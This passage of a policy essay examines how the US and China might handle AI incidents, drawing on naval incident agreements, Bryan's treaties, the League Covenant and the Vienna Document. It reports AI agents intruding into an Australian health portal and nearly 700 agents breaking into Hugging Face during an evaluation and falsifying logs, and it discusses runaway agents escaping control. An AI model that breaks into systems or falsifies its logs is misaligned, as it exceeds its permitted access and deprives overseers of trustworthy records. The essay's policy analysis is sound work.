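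Both rules would translate fairly well to AI. A state whose developer had lost control of an agent would have to report the loss, make sure the developer stopped the agent, and give the other side enough technical detail to find and remove it from its own networks. The government would need the legal power to give orders to its AI companies in an emergency. It would also have to decide how much to reveal, because a good description of the agent's methods might show how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

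The experts expect modest results at best. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have produced nearly as much as the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content for now if the two governments told each other how they see the risks. CISS, Xiao's center in Beijing, argues in a statement on AI risks for keeping channels open even while the two countries compete.

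### Waiting for the company

A government can only pass on what it knows, and it usually learns about an AI incident from the company involved or from the victim. The incidents of 2026 show how long it can take to find out.

On June 18, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government, a close ally of the United States, learned of the intrusion 84 days later, on September 10. A developer could have started and finished the 60-day run from the earlier example in that time.

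In the other well-known case, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a security evaluation. They falsified logs to hide what they were doing. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. So for the first nine days, the US government could not have learned from OpenAI whose agents they were. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government could have used a hotline to Beijing throughout that time, but it would have had no explanation to give.

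Triolo argues that both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. The clearest reporting deadlines in the United States so far come from California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later.

| Case or rule | Starting point | Time taken or allowed | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
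| Australian Medicare portal | The agent enters, June 18 | 84 days | Australian government |
| Hugging Face: disclosure by the victim | The attack begins, July 11 | 5 days | The public |
| Hugging Face: identification of the source | The attack begins, July 11 | 9 days | OpenAI |
| California law | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
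| New York law, from January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | State regulator |
| US-China channel | Not published | Not published | The other government |

The legal deadlines start only when the developer knows something has happened, so they don't speed up detection. If both laws had applied to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had used all the time they allowed, its report would have been due on August 4 under the California rule, 24 days after the attack began, and on July 23 under the New York rule, 12 days after. After either delay, it would hardly matter whether the message to Beijing took a minute or an hour.

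Neither law was designed to warn a foreign government. In California a report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may forward it to Washington but doesn't have to. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior. The falsified logs at Hugging Face might have met that last description, though lawyers could argue about the exception for tests. A developer probably would not have had to report an agent that entered a health portal but hurt nobody.

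China has much shorter deadlines for some incidents. Since November 2025, its cybersecurity rules have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious network incident. But regulators wrote those rules mainly for organizations that suffer a break-in, so the rules fit less well when a Chinese developer's own agent breaks into a computer abroad.

A longer list of reportable incidents and a 24-hour deadline would help, but a developer that monitors its agents poorly would still report late without breaking the law. A channel that let the victim's government ask "is this yours?" could partly remedy this. In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public four days before OpenAI identified its own agents, so such a question could have started the search earlier. The receiving government would need a contact on duty at each large developer, and the developers would need searchable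 records of what their agents had connected to.

This would work less well for models that anyone can download and run, which many Chinese developers publish. If an agent built on such a model carried out an attack, the developer might have no record of it, and the user could be in a third country. Beijing could truthfully reply that it did not know, but Washington would have little reason to be satisfied with that answer.

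### Training runs and planned attacks

Everything the two governments have published about the channel deals with incidents. No public text mentions notice of a training run, questions about a data center, or a warning before an attack. Bessent's exchange of testing practices comes closest to covering future models, but laboratories can compare testing methods without revealing what they are about to train.

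The understanding on military AI would not rule out a preventive strike either. It keeps humans involved in major military decisions, so a president could order the bombing of a data center and still comply with it. The planned memorandum between the two militaries could be more relevant, since officers would carry out such an attack and watch for one. But its terms are not public, and China could still decline calls, as it did in 2023.

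A worried government might still use the incident channel to ask about a rival's site. Johnson and Kosygin could write whatever they chose on the Washington-Moscow line, and an official who can telephone the developer could answer such a question faster than an embassy could. But the answer would be only a claim. Kosygin's navy could watch the planes that Johnson told him about, while Beijing could not look inside an American data center unless the two countries had also agreed on inspections.

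A government that has decided on a surprise attack has good reason not to warn its target. Before its Oreshnik strike on Dnipro, Russia notified the United States but not Ukraine.

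## Could rules like those for ships at sea stop accidents from being taken for attacks?

A hotline lets a government explain an accident after it happens. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies went further and agreed on how to behave near each other, so that accidents would be rarer and look less like attacks.

The United States and the Soviet Union had good reason to agree on rules for their ships and aircraft at sea. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the American aircraft carrier *Essex* and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade of such encounters, in which aircraft flew low over ships, ships bumped each other on purpose and crews staged mock attacks. On May 25, 1972, the American navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents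 at Sea agreement in Moscow.

### What the two navies agreed

*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova 2016) sets out the agreement's main terms. Ships must stay "well clear" of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations, or its ships while they launch aircraft or take on supplies. A ship may follow and watch another if it keeps far enough away to avoid a collision and doesn't embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching. The agreement gives no minimum distance in meters. The two sides referred that question to a committee, and captains had to use their judgment. Each navy therefore accepted that the other would keep spying on it, and the rules governed only how it did so.

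The agreement also bans simulated attacks. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or shine lights onto their bridges. A captain who sees a gun turn toward his ship can't tell a drill from a real attack, so banning such drills reduces false alarms.

Ships signal their intentions with the international code of flags and lights, and since 1974 they have also used a supplementary code of their own. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés in the two capitals, and their delegations meet once a year to review incidents.

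The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to the fleet, sets out the American side of this procedure. A crew must report a possible violation promptly and, within 15 working days, send a detailed account with times, positions, signals and preferably video. Commanders keep the evidence until they have the results of the review. Under the instruction, talks with the Russian attaché about an incident are not diplomatic protests, so officers can raise a complaint without starting a political dispute.

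### How much credit it deserves

Pedrozo repeats a retired admiral's figure that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war in October 1973, and he reports no serious incident between them. According to FAS, Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

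These figures depend on what crews chose to report. In a 2022 message to its fleet, the U.S. Navy acknowledged that crews were underreporting incidents with Russia. The timing also makes it hard to isolate the agreement's effect. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* says the agreement came about when President Nixon was trying to improve relations with Moscow. Friendlier relations might have made captains more careful even without new rules.

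The 1980s are a better test because relations were bad. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the American ship *Harlan County* went to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Americans alleged six violations in eight days and two more later that month. Some officials wanted to postpone the yearly review, but a legal adviser objected that the Soviets could then claim a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule, though it declined the usual lavish excursions.

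In 1983 Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the yearly meeting, "those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was hardly neutral, but he was describing changes to specific practices during one of the worst years of the Cold War, so friendlier relations can't have caused them.

The agreement did not stop deliberate pressure. In February 1988 two Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The encounter took place inside the Soviet territorial sea, where the agreement does not apply.

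### Why the rules with China did less

The maritime safety agreement that the United States and China signed in January 1998 provided for yearly consultations but left out the system of signals. Winkler, who advised the American delegation, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023 that the American negotiators also kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase sounded like the Cold War.

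In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a code of signals for unplanned encounters. Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* describes the code as not legally binding. In November the American and Chinese defense ministers signed rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on aiming weapons, and ten months later they added rules for aircraft. American officials told MarineLink that the new arrangements had helped prevent any repeat of the worst incidents of 2013 and 2014.

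By 2015, Washington and Beijing had most of the formal arrangements that Washington and Moscow had, but dangerous encounters continued. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports that the United States complained in December 2022 that a Chinese combat aircraft had maneuvered unsafely to push an American surveillance plane away from a Chinese-Russian exercise.

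The main reason is probably that China and the United States want different things. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail wherever they liked. China wants foreign military ships and aircraft to stop gathering intelligence within 200 nautical miles of its coast, where the United States insists on its right to operate. Keeping a safe distance does not settle a dispute about whether the ship should be there. Winkler quotes an American admiral who believed that Chinese crews were under orders to be more aggressive. If so, the crews were acting deliberately, and a code of signals would make little difference.

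China also acts through vessels that rules between navies do not cover. In March 2009, two cargo ships, working with a Chinese navy ship and two civilian patrol vessels, tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing. The cargo ships then stopped in front of the *Impeccable*, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo attributes most of the interference between 2005 and 2009 to Chinese civilian agencies.

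Winkler adds that the arrangements with China are between defense ministries, and that the Chinese leadership has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan. The worst interruption he reports in the US-Soviet reviews was a delay of about six months in 1985, after an American officer was killed in East Germany. Publicity is another obstacle. A Soviet admiral once admitted at a private review that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would do the same after the Pentagon had released a video of the encounter.

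### Two accidents that could look like attacks

Similar rules for AI would have to deal with two kinds of event. An autonomous agent from one country might break into the other country's computers without any official having ordered it to, or a training cluster might fail and its owner might suspect sabotage.

An older treaty comes close to covering the break-in. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990), which the American and Soviet military chiefs signed in 1989, deals with interference in the networks that control armed forces. A side that detects dangerous interference may tell the other, which must quickly stop its activities if it finds they are the cause. The treaty also covers troops who stray across a border. They must keep trying to contact the other side, take account of its instructions, and then leave or go where it sends them.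 But the treaty applies only to armed forces operating near each other in peacetime, so it would not cover a commercial agent on a hospital's server.

Failed clusters are harder because breakdowns are routine. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, the example cluster of 100,000 H100s would have

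(419 / 54) × (100,000 / 16,384) ≈ 47 interruptions a day,

or about 2,800 over a 60-day run. In six of Meta's cases, chips produced wrong results without any error message. At the same rate, the example run would have about 40 such cases, and silent errors are what a careful saboteur would try to cause. A government that expects sabotage could find something suspicious in almost any run.

Five naval practices could be adapted to these events:

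| Practice | At sea | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of responsibility | Each navy reports collisions and damage through the other's attaché | Within 24 hours of a question, a government answers "ours", "not ours" or "still checking", then sends updates |
| Preserved logs | The US Navy keeps video, positions and signals until after the review | Developers keep records of their agents' outside connections; the owner of a failed cluster keeps its error and sensor records |
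| Expert contact | Naval officers talk to naval officers | Named engineers may compare evidence without speaking for their governments |
| No disruption of safety systems | Crews may not aim weapons, even for practice | Neither state tampers with fire protection, emergency cooling or the controls for shutting down an AI system |
| Yearly review | The navies meet in private | Technical delegations go through the year's cases in private |

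### Where the comparison with ships breaks down

A captain can usually see the flag of the ship that hit his. An AI agent is harder to identify because its traffic may come through rented servers in a third country. Even its developer may not recognize the traffic for days, as happened with the break-in at Hugging Face. A strict deadline for accepting responsibility would therefore lead to false denials, so the rule must allow "still checking" as an answer.

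Agents could also carry something like a call sign. On the radio, American and Russian crews identify themselves as "U.S. WARSHIP" and "RUSSIAN WARSHIP". A developer could attach a signed label to its agents' traffic, so a victim would know at once whom to ask. An agent that had escaped control might drop the label, and a spy would never use one, but labels would settle the simpler cases quickly.

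False claims of an accident are harder to handle than real accidents. A spy agency whose intrusion was discovered could blame a runaway AI agent, and a rule that forgives accidents would give it an excuse. The rule would have to make that excuse hard to use, for example by requiring a government that claims an accident to name the developer, hand over the agent's records and help remove it from the victim's network. An intelligence service would not want to do that for a deliberate operation, although it could prepare a front company to take the blame.

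Logs are useful only if nobody has altered them, and the agents at Hugging Face falsified theirs. Developers would have to store the records where agents can't change them. They could also send the other government a daily cryptographic commitment, like those that inspectors would use to check a training run. The victim has its own records to compare, just as each ship has its own film of an encounter. But those records may show how the victim detected the intruder, which would help the next intruder avoid detection, so each side would probably share only extracts.

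Private companies are a bigger difficulty with AI than they were at sea. The European Leadership Network, a research group, criticizes the naval agreements for neglecting civilian activities. A 1973 protocol protects merchant ships from simulated attacks, but it requires no special signals or other action from them. With AI, one company may own the agent and another the computers it enters. Both may fear lawsuits if their engineers speak frankly, and the two companies may be competitors. Each government would need a law that requires developers to keep logs and protects what they disclose under the agreement. Each would also have to answer for every developer on its territory. Otherwise, a government could use a company as China used the cargo ships around the *Impeccable*.

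The ban on tampering with safety systems resembles the ban on aiming guns. Neither side could verify compliance in advance, since intruders hide. But an owner that found foreign code in its fire protection system would not have to wonder whether the intruder was only spying. If each side believed the other was obeying the ban, a failure of those systems would also be less alarming.

A broader ban would meet more resistance, because cyberattacks on cooling or power are part of the MAIM escalation ladder and a state that relies on such threats would not give them up. If it did, its next option might be bombing. The rule should therefore protect only systems whose failure could kill people or leave an AI system running out of control. Some planners might refuse to exempt even emergency cooling.

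A yearly review is slow for AI, since a training run can start and finish between meetings, but it might still suit minor cases. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, proposes sorting naval incidents by color, with a dedicated channel for the dangerous "red" ones and a way to escalate patterns among the minor "green" ones. For AI, the new US-China incident channel could take the urgent cases, while delegations looked for patterns among the minor ones, such as one developer's agents repeatedly probing Chinese ministries. The delegations would have to meet in private and keep meeting during disputes. An agreement between the two presidents might help with that, since Winkler thinks an accord between ministries carries too little weight in Beijing.

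Submarines may be the closest naval comparison to state hackers, because both depend on secrecy. The 1972 agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. A submarine that signals its position gives up its main advantage. In February 1992 the American submarine *Baton Rouge*, on a covert mission near Murmansk, collided with a Russian one. State hackers have less reason than a submarine's crew to want safety rules, because they are in no physical danger if something goes wrong.

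Runaway agents are therefore the most promising subject for an agreement. Neither government wants them, and admitting to one wouldn't necessarily expose a spy. When a cluster fails, the rules would mostly help its owner avoid accusing anyone before checking for a broken chip. An accused state can't prove that it did nothing, and it is unlikely to admit to real sabotage.

### Spies who reassure

Both states would keep spying under any such agreement, and some of that spying may be useful. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, after the first satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet long-range missile launchers. In the arms treaties they signed on May 26, 1972, the day after the Incidents at Sea agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere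 with the satellites that the other used to check compliance.

A spy could do the same for an AI project. Suppose Chinese hackers read an American developer's internal test results and learn that the supposed superintelligence still fails at ordinary office work. Beijing may believe these results more readily than an official notice, because the developer did not write them for Chinese readers. On this argument, a developer that locks out every spy protects its model from theft but also leaves the rival to guess what the model can do, and the rival may overestimate it.

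The spies might instead find that the project is further along than expected. The developer could also plant files showing poor results for them to find, and a government that suspected this would learn little from bad test scores.

A more serious objection is that a hacker who can read files on a training cluster may also be able to copy the model weights, corrupt the run or shut the machines down, whereas a satellite cannot damage the missile it photographs. In February 2024, American agencies warned that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport operators so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. An owner who finds an intruder in its cluster has little way of knowing whether the intruder came to watch, steal or sabotage, and would be foolish to assume it came only to watch.

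An accident can also look like an attack if investigators find spies on the system. Suppose one of the example cluster's 40 or so silent errors ruins a week of work. The investigators find a broken chip, but they also find Chinese hackers who had been reading test results for months and never tampered with the run. Few investigators would then tell the president that the chip was to blame.

Governments could reduce this danger by keeping their spies out of the cluster's control systems, much as surveillance ships keep their distance. Each government might quietly tolerate the theft of emails and reports from a developer's offices but treat any intrusion into the control systems as preparation for sabotage. Spies could still learn a good deal, because test results often circulate by email. But neither government could put permission to spy in writing, so each would have to infer the limit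 from how the other reacted when it caught someone.

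## Can states be held to consult before they strike?

Rules for handling accidents do little to restrain a government that has understood a rival's AI project correctly and is considering an attack on it. A treaty could still require that government to talk first and not to attack during the talks. States have signed such treaties since 1913, when war was lawful and a promise to delay it was considered progress.

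### A year to cool off

William Jennings Bryan, the American secretary of state, offered every government a treaty built on the same few principles, which he explained to the press in *Progress of the Peace Treaties* (Bryan, 1914). When diplomacy failed, the two countries would send their dispute, whatever its subject, to a commission of five. Each country would choose one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and the two governments would agree on the fifth member. The commission had a year to report, and neither country could resort to force until it did, after which both were free to act as they chose.

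That freedom let governments submit any dispute to Bryan's commission, which only investigated. Older arbitration treaties bound states to accept a verdict, so governments exempted disputes about their independence, honor and vital interests, the disputes they fight over. Bryan expected the year to give people time to calm down and to separate "questions of fact from questions of honor".

The treaties prohibited different acts. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914) contains a promise not to "declare war or begin hostilities". In the French treaty, which the U.S. State Department has published, the two governments ruled out "any act of force". The French wording would suit AI projects better, because a state that bombed one building or wrecked its cooling system by cyberattack might claim that it had not begun hostilities.

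In his interview on July 26, 1914, Bryan predicted that the treaties would make war almost impossible. Two days later Austria-Hungary, which had accepted his plan in principle, declared war on Serbia. Each treaty applied only between the United States and one other country, so none covered that dispute. Bryan then urged Germany to sign, so that any German-American dispute during the war would be investigated before the two countries went to war. Germany never signed. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing more than 120 Americans, Bryan wanted to offer Germany an investigation anyway. President Wilson took a harder line, and Bryan resigned.

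So the treaties were never tested between two countries that were close to fighting each other. The best-known commission met in the early 1990s under the treaty with Chile. It set the compensation for a 1976 car bombing in Washington, in which Chilean agents killed Orlando Letelier, an exiled Chilean politician, and an American colleague.

### Three months, then war

The founders of the League of Nations built the same idea into a standing organization. Under Article 12 of its Covenant, in the amended text printed by the UK Foreign Office, members had to take any dispute "likely to lead to a rupture" to arbitration, a court or the League's Council. They could not go to war until three months after the decision or report. The Council had six months to report, so the delay could last nine months.

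The procedure had one clear success, in October 1925. Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a shooting on the border, the Council told both sides to stop, and Greece withdrew and paid compensation. Greece was a small state, and all the great powers on the Council wanted the same thing.

Large states behaved differently. Japan began seizing Manchuria in September 1931 without declaring war, and it had already set up a government there when the League's investigators published their report a year later. Italy and Ethiopia clashed at Walwal in December 1934. Italy shipped an army to East Africa during ten months of arbitration and debate, then invaded in October 1935. Within days a committee of the Council found that Italy had broken Article 12. The League imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Italy conquered the country.

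In Ethiopia the delay helped the attacker, which needed months to bring up its troops. With an AI project, delay would more likely help the accused, which would keep improving its model during the talks.

### Urgent consultations in 1973

The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973) requires the United States and the Soviet Union to consult when there appears to be a risk of nuclear war. Under Article IV, if relations anywhere appear to involve such a risk between the two countries, or between either of them and another country, they must "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it. Article II commits them to refrain from threatening or using force in circumstances that may endanger peace. The agreement sets no waiting period, does not specify who should consult whom or how long the talks must last, and does not restrict what armed forces may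 do meanwhile.

It faced a test four months later, during the Arab-Israeli war. Brezhnev (1973), in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, proposed that Soviet and American troops go to Egypt together to enforce a ceasefire. If the Americans would not join, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". The message reached Washington at 10 p.m. on October 24. Within hours the United States had raised its forces to DEFCON 3, a higher state of alert. Nixon later wrote that "words were not making our point". The National Security Archive attributes the order to Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Henry Kissinger, who wanted to deter a Soviet intervention.

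The White House also told Brezhnev in its reply that unilateral action would violate Article II. Brezhnev answered the same day, and the Soviet Union sent in no troops. Dobrynin (1973), in *Record of Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, noted Kissinger's clear satisfaction with Brezhnev's answer.

Either government could have called this exchange an urgent consultation and the other's conduct a threat. A duty this loose is hard to rely on because it is hard to break. The alert probably did at least as much as the agreement to settle the matter, though the Americans could quote the agreement.

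### Ukraine asks Russia to explain

The Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, is a set of confidence-building measures among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). As Raynova summarizes its rules on unusual military activity, a state worried about unscheduled activity by another state's forces outside their normal peacetime locations may ask for an explanation. It gives its reasons and, as far as it can, the type and place of the activity. The other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not satisfy the state that asked, the states concerned meet first, and then all members meet. The procedure does not oblige the other state to stop the activity.

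Ukraine used the procedure on February 11, 2022. According to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*, Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba asked Russia for the purpose, exact location and end date of its activities near Ukraine, and for the number and type of units and equipment. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours. On February 13, Kuleba requested a meeting with Russia and all the other members within another 48 hours. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Seeks Urgent Russia-OSCE Meeting Over Troop Buildup* (2022) put the number of Russian troops near the border at about 130,000.

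Moscow then wrote back. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Russia was conducting no significant military activity that required notice, so the procedure did not apply and Russia would not attend meetings under it. Suspilne reported that Ukraine rejected the letter as late and lacking substance. Forty-four states met without Russia on February 16.

They met again on February 18, again without Russia. The record of that session, the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), includes Ukraine's estimate that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops close by, with more than 1,800 tanks and 54 Iskander missile launch systems. Russia had announced that some units were going home, but Ukraine replied that it had heard similar statements in April 2021, when much of the equipment stayed behind. Canada's delegation pointed out that Russia regularly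 used the Vienna Document to inspect other countries while obstructing requests about its own forces. Russia invaded on February 24, thirteen days after Ukraine's first request.

The procedure ran on schedule. Within a week it had established on the record, in front of most of Europe, that Russia would not explain the army on its neighbor's border, and Russia's silence proved an accurate sign of the attack. But Russia had already decided to attack or was very near deciding, and an obligation to explain could not change that. Russia also avoided the obligation easily by disputing whether its activity was "significant", which the rule allowed the accused state to do.

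Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes the document as a model for confidence-building measures on military AI, in and beyond the OSCE region. Ukraine was the likely victim when it asked questions under the document, but in a crisis over a preventive strike on an AI project, the state asking would be the likely attacker. It might take a refusal to answer as proof that it should bomb, though an innocent owner could have good commercial reasons to refuse. An AI clause therefore needs questions that the accused can answer without revealing how its model works.

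### Israel attacks Iran before the sixth round

American and Iranian negotiators began talks on Iran's nuclear program in April 2025. President Trump was threatening military action if diplomacy failed, according to The New Arab's *US-Iran nuclear talks in Oman cancelled as Iran and Israel trade strikes*. By June the negotiators had held five rounds and were stuck on whether Iran could keep enriching uranium. Iran insisted on keeping a civilian program, and American officials had moved toward allowing no enrichment, according to Argus Media's *Iran suggests upcoming nuclear talks with US are off* (2025).

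On Thursday, June 12, Oman, the mediator, confirmed a sixth round of US-Iran nuclear talks in Muscat that Sunday. Iran International reported that the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, was to review Iran's response to the latest American proposal there, although diplomats already suspected that the meeting might be postponed. Israel attacked early on Friday, killing military commanders and scientists and bombing nuclear sites with the stated aim of stopping Iran from building an atomic weapon, according to Gulf Today's *No Iran US nuclear talks on Sunday says mediator Oman* (2025). Iranian leaders reportedly had not expected an attack before the Sunday meeting.

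Oman called off the round of talks. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said that Israel could not have attacked without Washington's permission and that nobody could claim to negotiate while allowing such an attack, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran says nuclear talks with US meaningless after Israel attack* (2025). Washington denied complicity and advised Iran to keep negotiating.

Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and on the day Israel attacked he wrote that it was day 61. On June 19 the White House, citing a chance of negotiations, announced that he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites less than three days later.

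The war of 2026 also began during diplomacy. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on February 26 and planned further technical talks, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28.

None of these attacks broke a consultation treaty, because the parties had not signed one. Arguably, the talks were failing and the attacks would have come a little later anyway. They still weakened the case for consultation. An accused state now has two recent examples in which a scheduled meeting did not protect the target and may have lowered its guard. The first also shows that a promise between two governments offers little protection if an ally of one can carry out the strike. The agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear installations bars each from encouraging or taking part in an attack by somebody else, and a clause on AI would need the same wording.

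### A clause for AI

Suppose that the American developer from the earlier example is on day 20 of its 60-day run. Beijing has received a notice describing a commercial model, but its intelligence service now believes that the run serves a weapons program. A clause between the two governments could take them through six steps:

| Step | What the alarmed state does | What the accused state does |
|---|---|---|
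| Alarm | Names the site and invokes the clause | Acknowledges the alarm, saves a copy of the model and pauses the run |
| Evidence | States what it has seen, what it fears and which findings would settle the matter | Preserves all records of the run |
| Reply | Asks follow-up questions | Answers each question within 48 hours |
| Inspection | Sends its engineers as half of a joint team | Admits the team to the named site |
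| Report | Gives its evidence to a commission | Does the same, and comments on the draft |
| Expiry | May publish the report or take the dispute to the UN Security Council | May resume the run |

Only a very senior official should be able to raise the alarm, because doing so stops an expensive project and increases tension between two militaries. If Beijing raises it, Washington should not be able to reply, as Moscow did in 2022, that the activity falls outside the rules. To prevent this, the clause could cover any site that either state names.

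The evidence step is awkward for the alarmed state, which may have learned of the danger from a spy. The Vienna Document requires the type and location of an activity only "to the extent possible", and an AI clause could be as lenient about sources. But it should require a specific question, such as "Is this run using data from weapons tests, and may our engineers look at a sample?" The owner might not want to answer that, but a suspicious government could accept an answer to it, whereas it would accept no answer to "Explain your intentions".

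A joint team could not yet prove what the machines had computed, so the clause would have to allow "unresolved" as a finding.

Bryan's commission of five is a reasonable model for the report, provided that the members are in office before the crisis, because two states already in a dispute will also disagree about the fifth member. His treaty with Britain required both governments to appoint the members within six months of ratification. Bryan's *The Twenty Peace Treaties* lists the remedies that some countries added for disagreement over the fifth member. In the treaty with Argentina, for example, the president of the Swiss Federation would choose. The commission should stick to facts such as the size of the run, its data and whether it stopped, because a government won't let five experts decide whether a rival's model threatens its survival.

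Most of the treaties also let the commission offer its services without being asked. Bryan thought this would help when tensions were high and each government was afraid to ask first. It might help even more with AI, since asking for an investigation would reveal to a rival that somebody is watching its data center.

Bryan's treaty with Chile provided for up to six months of renewed negotiation after the report. An AI clause would leave far less time, but even a few days would let leaders read the findings before the run resumes.

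### Why the run has to stop

Without a standstill, the accused state benefits from consultation because it can keep training during the talks. Suppose the consultation period is 30 days, though a workable one might have to be shorter, and Beijing raises the alarm on day 20, when the run is one-third complete. If the cluster keeps working, it performs another 10²⁶ FLOP during the talks, and the run is five-sixths complete on day 50. The American negotiators would have good reason to stall. Chinese planners would foresee this and might advise against raising the alarm at all.

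Bryan ran into the same problem. His first five treaties, with Salvador, Guatemala, Panama, Honduras and Nicaragua, barred both parties from increasing their military or naval programs during the investigation. He had suggested this ban because he thought governments might object to a year's delay if the other side could spend it preparing for war. The Netherlands signed without the ban, and of the later treaties he described in July 1914, only the one with Persia kept it. None of the six countries that accepted it was a naval power, and a state that is building nothing can easily agree to a standstill. Argentina, which was having two battleships built in American shipyards, signed without it.

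The paragraph also let a party that felt threatened by a third country resume its program by writing to the other in confidence, which released the other party too. An American government would probably want the same right in case Russia or someone else was catching up, and would then be tempted to find such a threat whenever it wanted to continue training.

The strongest reason to refuse a standstill is the risk of a false alarm. At $30,000 each, the 100,000 chips in the example cost $3 billion. If they last four years, an idle day wastes about $2 million of hardware, and an idle month about $62 million. A government could refund that money, but the lost month matters more if competitors use it to advance. A state that is behind could raise an alarm about every large run its rival starts. If three alarms in a year each stopped training for a month, the leader would lose a quarter of its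 training time.

Drafters could discourage false alarms by requiring the alarmed state to pause a similar-sized run of its own for the same period. This would deter a state with comparable AI projects more than one that is behind, which may have no such run to pause. Drafters could also allow only one alarm per run unless new facts emerge, and let the commission end a standstill early when the evidence is weak. Each safeguard gives the accused state a way to argue for an early restart, so the alarmed state will trust the standstill a little less.

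The clause should also bar the alarmed state from preparing a strike during the talks. If Beijing moved bombers and missile units into position while the talks went on, Washington would respond with an alert like the one in 1973, and the talks would be about the forces rather than the data center. Inspectors can check the pause in training fairly easily, since chips that stop training draw much less power. They can less easily confirm that the developer has not continued from a saved copy at another site, so the rule has to cover the training run wherever its machines are.

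### Surprise, chips and copies

A military planner will object that invoking the consultation clause gives the target weeks to prepare. How much that warning hurts the attacker depends on the kind of attack. Covert sabotage depends almost entirely on surprise, because an owner that knows of the danger can disconnect the cluster and search it for intruders. A state whose hackers are already inside a rival's data center would probably not invoke the clause, because doing so would give up its best option.

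Advance warning weakens an air strike less, because the target can bring up air defenses and send its staff home but cannot move the building. Nuclear material is easier to move. Satellite photographs from June 19, 2025, show trucks lined up at Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, three days before American bombers struck it. For months after the war, international inspectors could not verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

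The chips are closer to the building than to the uranium in how hard they are to move. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers weighing about 1,600 tonnes, not counting racks and cooling. The owner would have to shut them down, truck them to another building with more than 100 megawatts of power, and reconnect them there. Satellites would probably detect the move, and the clause could forbid it.

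The model itself is a different matter. Suppose that it has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and that each takes two bytes. The weights then fill two terabytes. Over an ordinary fast link of ten gigabits per second, copying them takes

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / (10¹⁰ bits per second) = 1,600 seconds,

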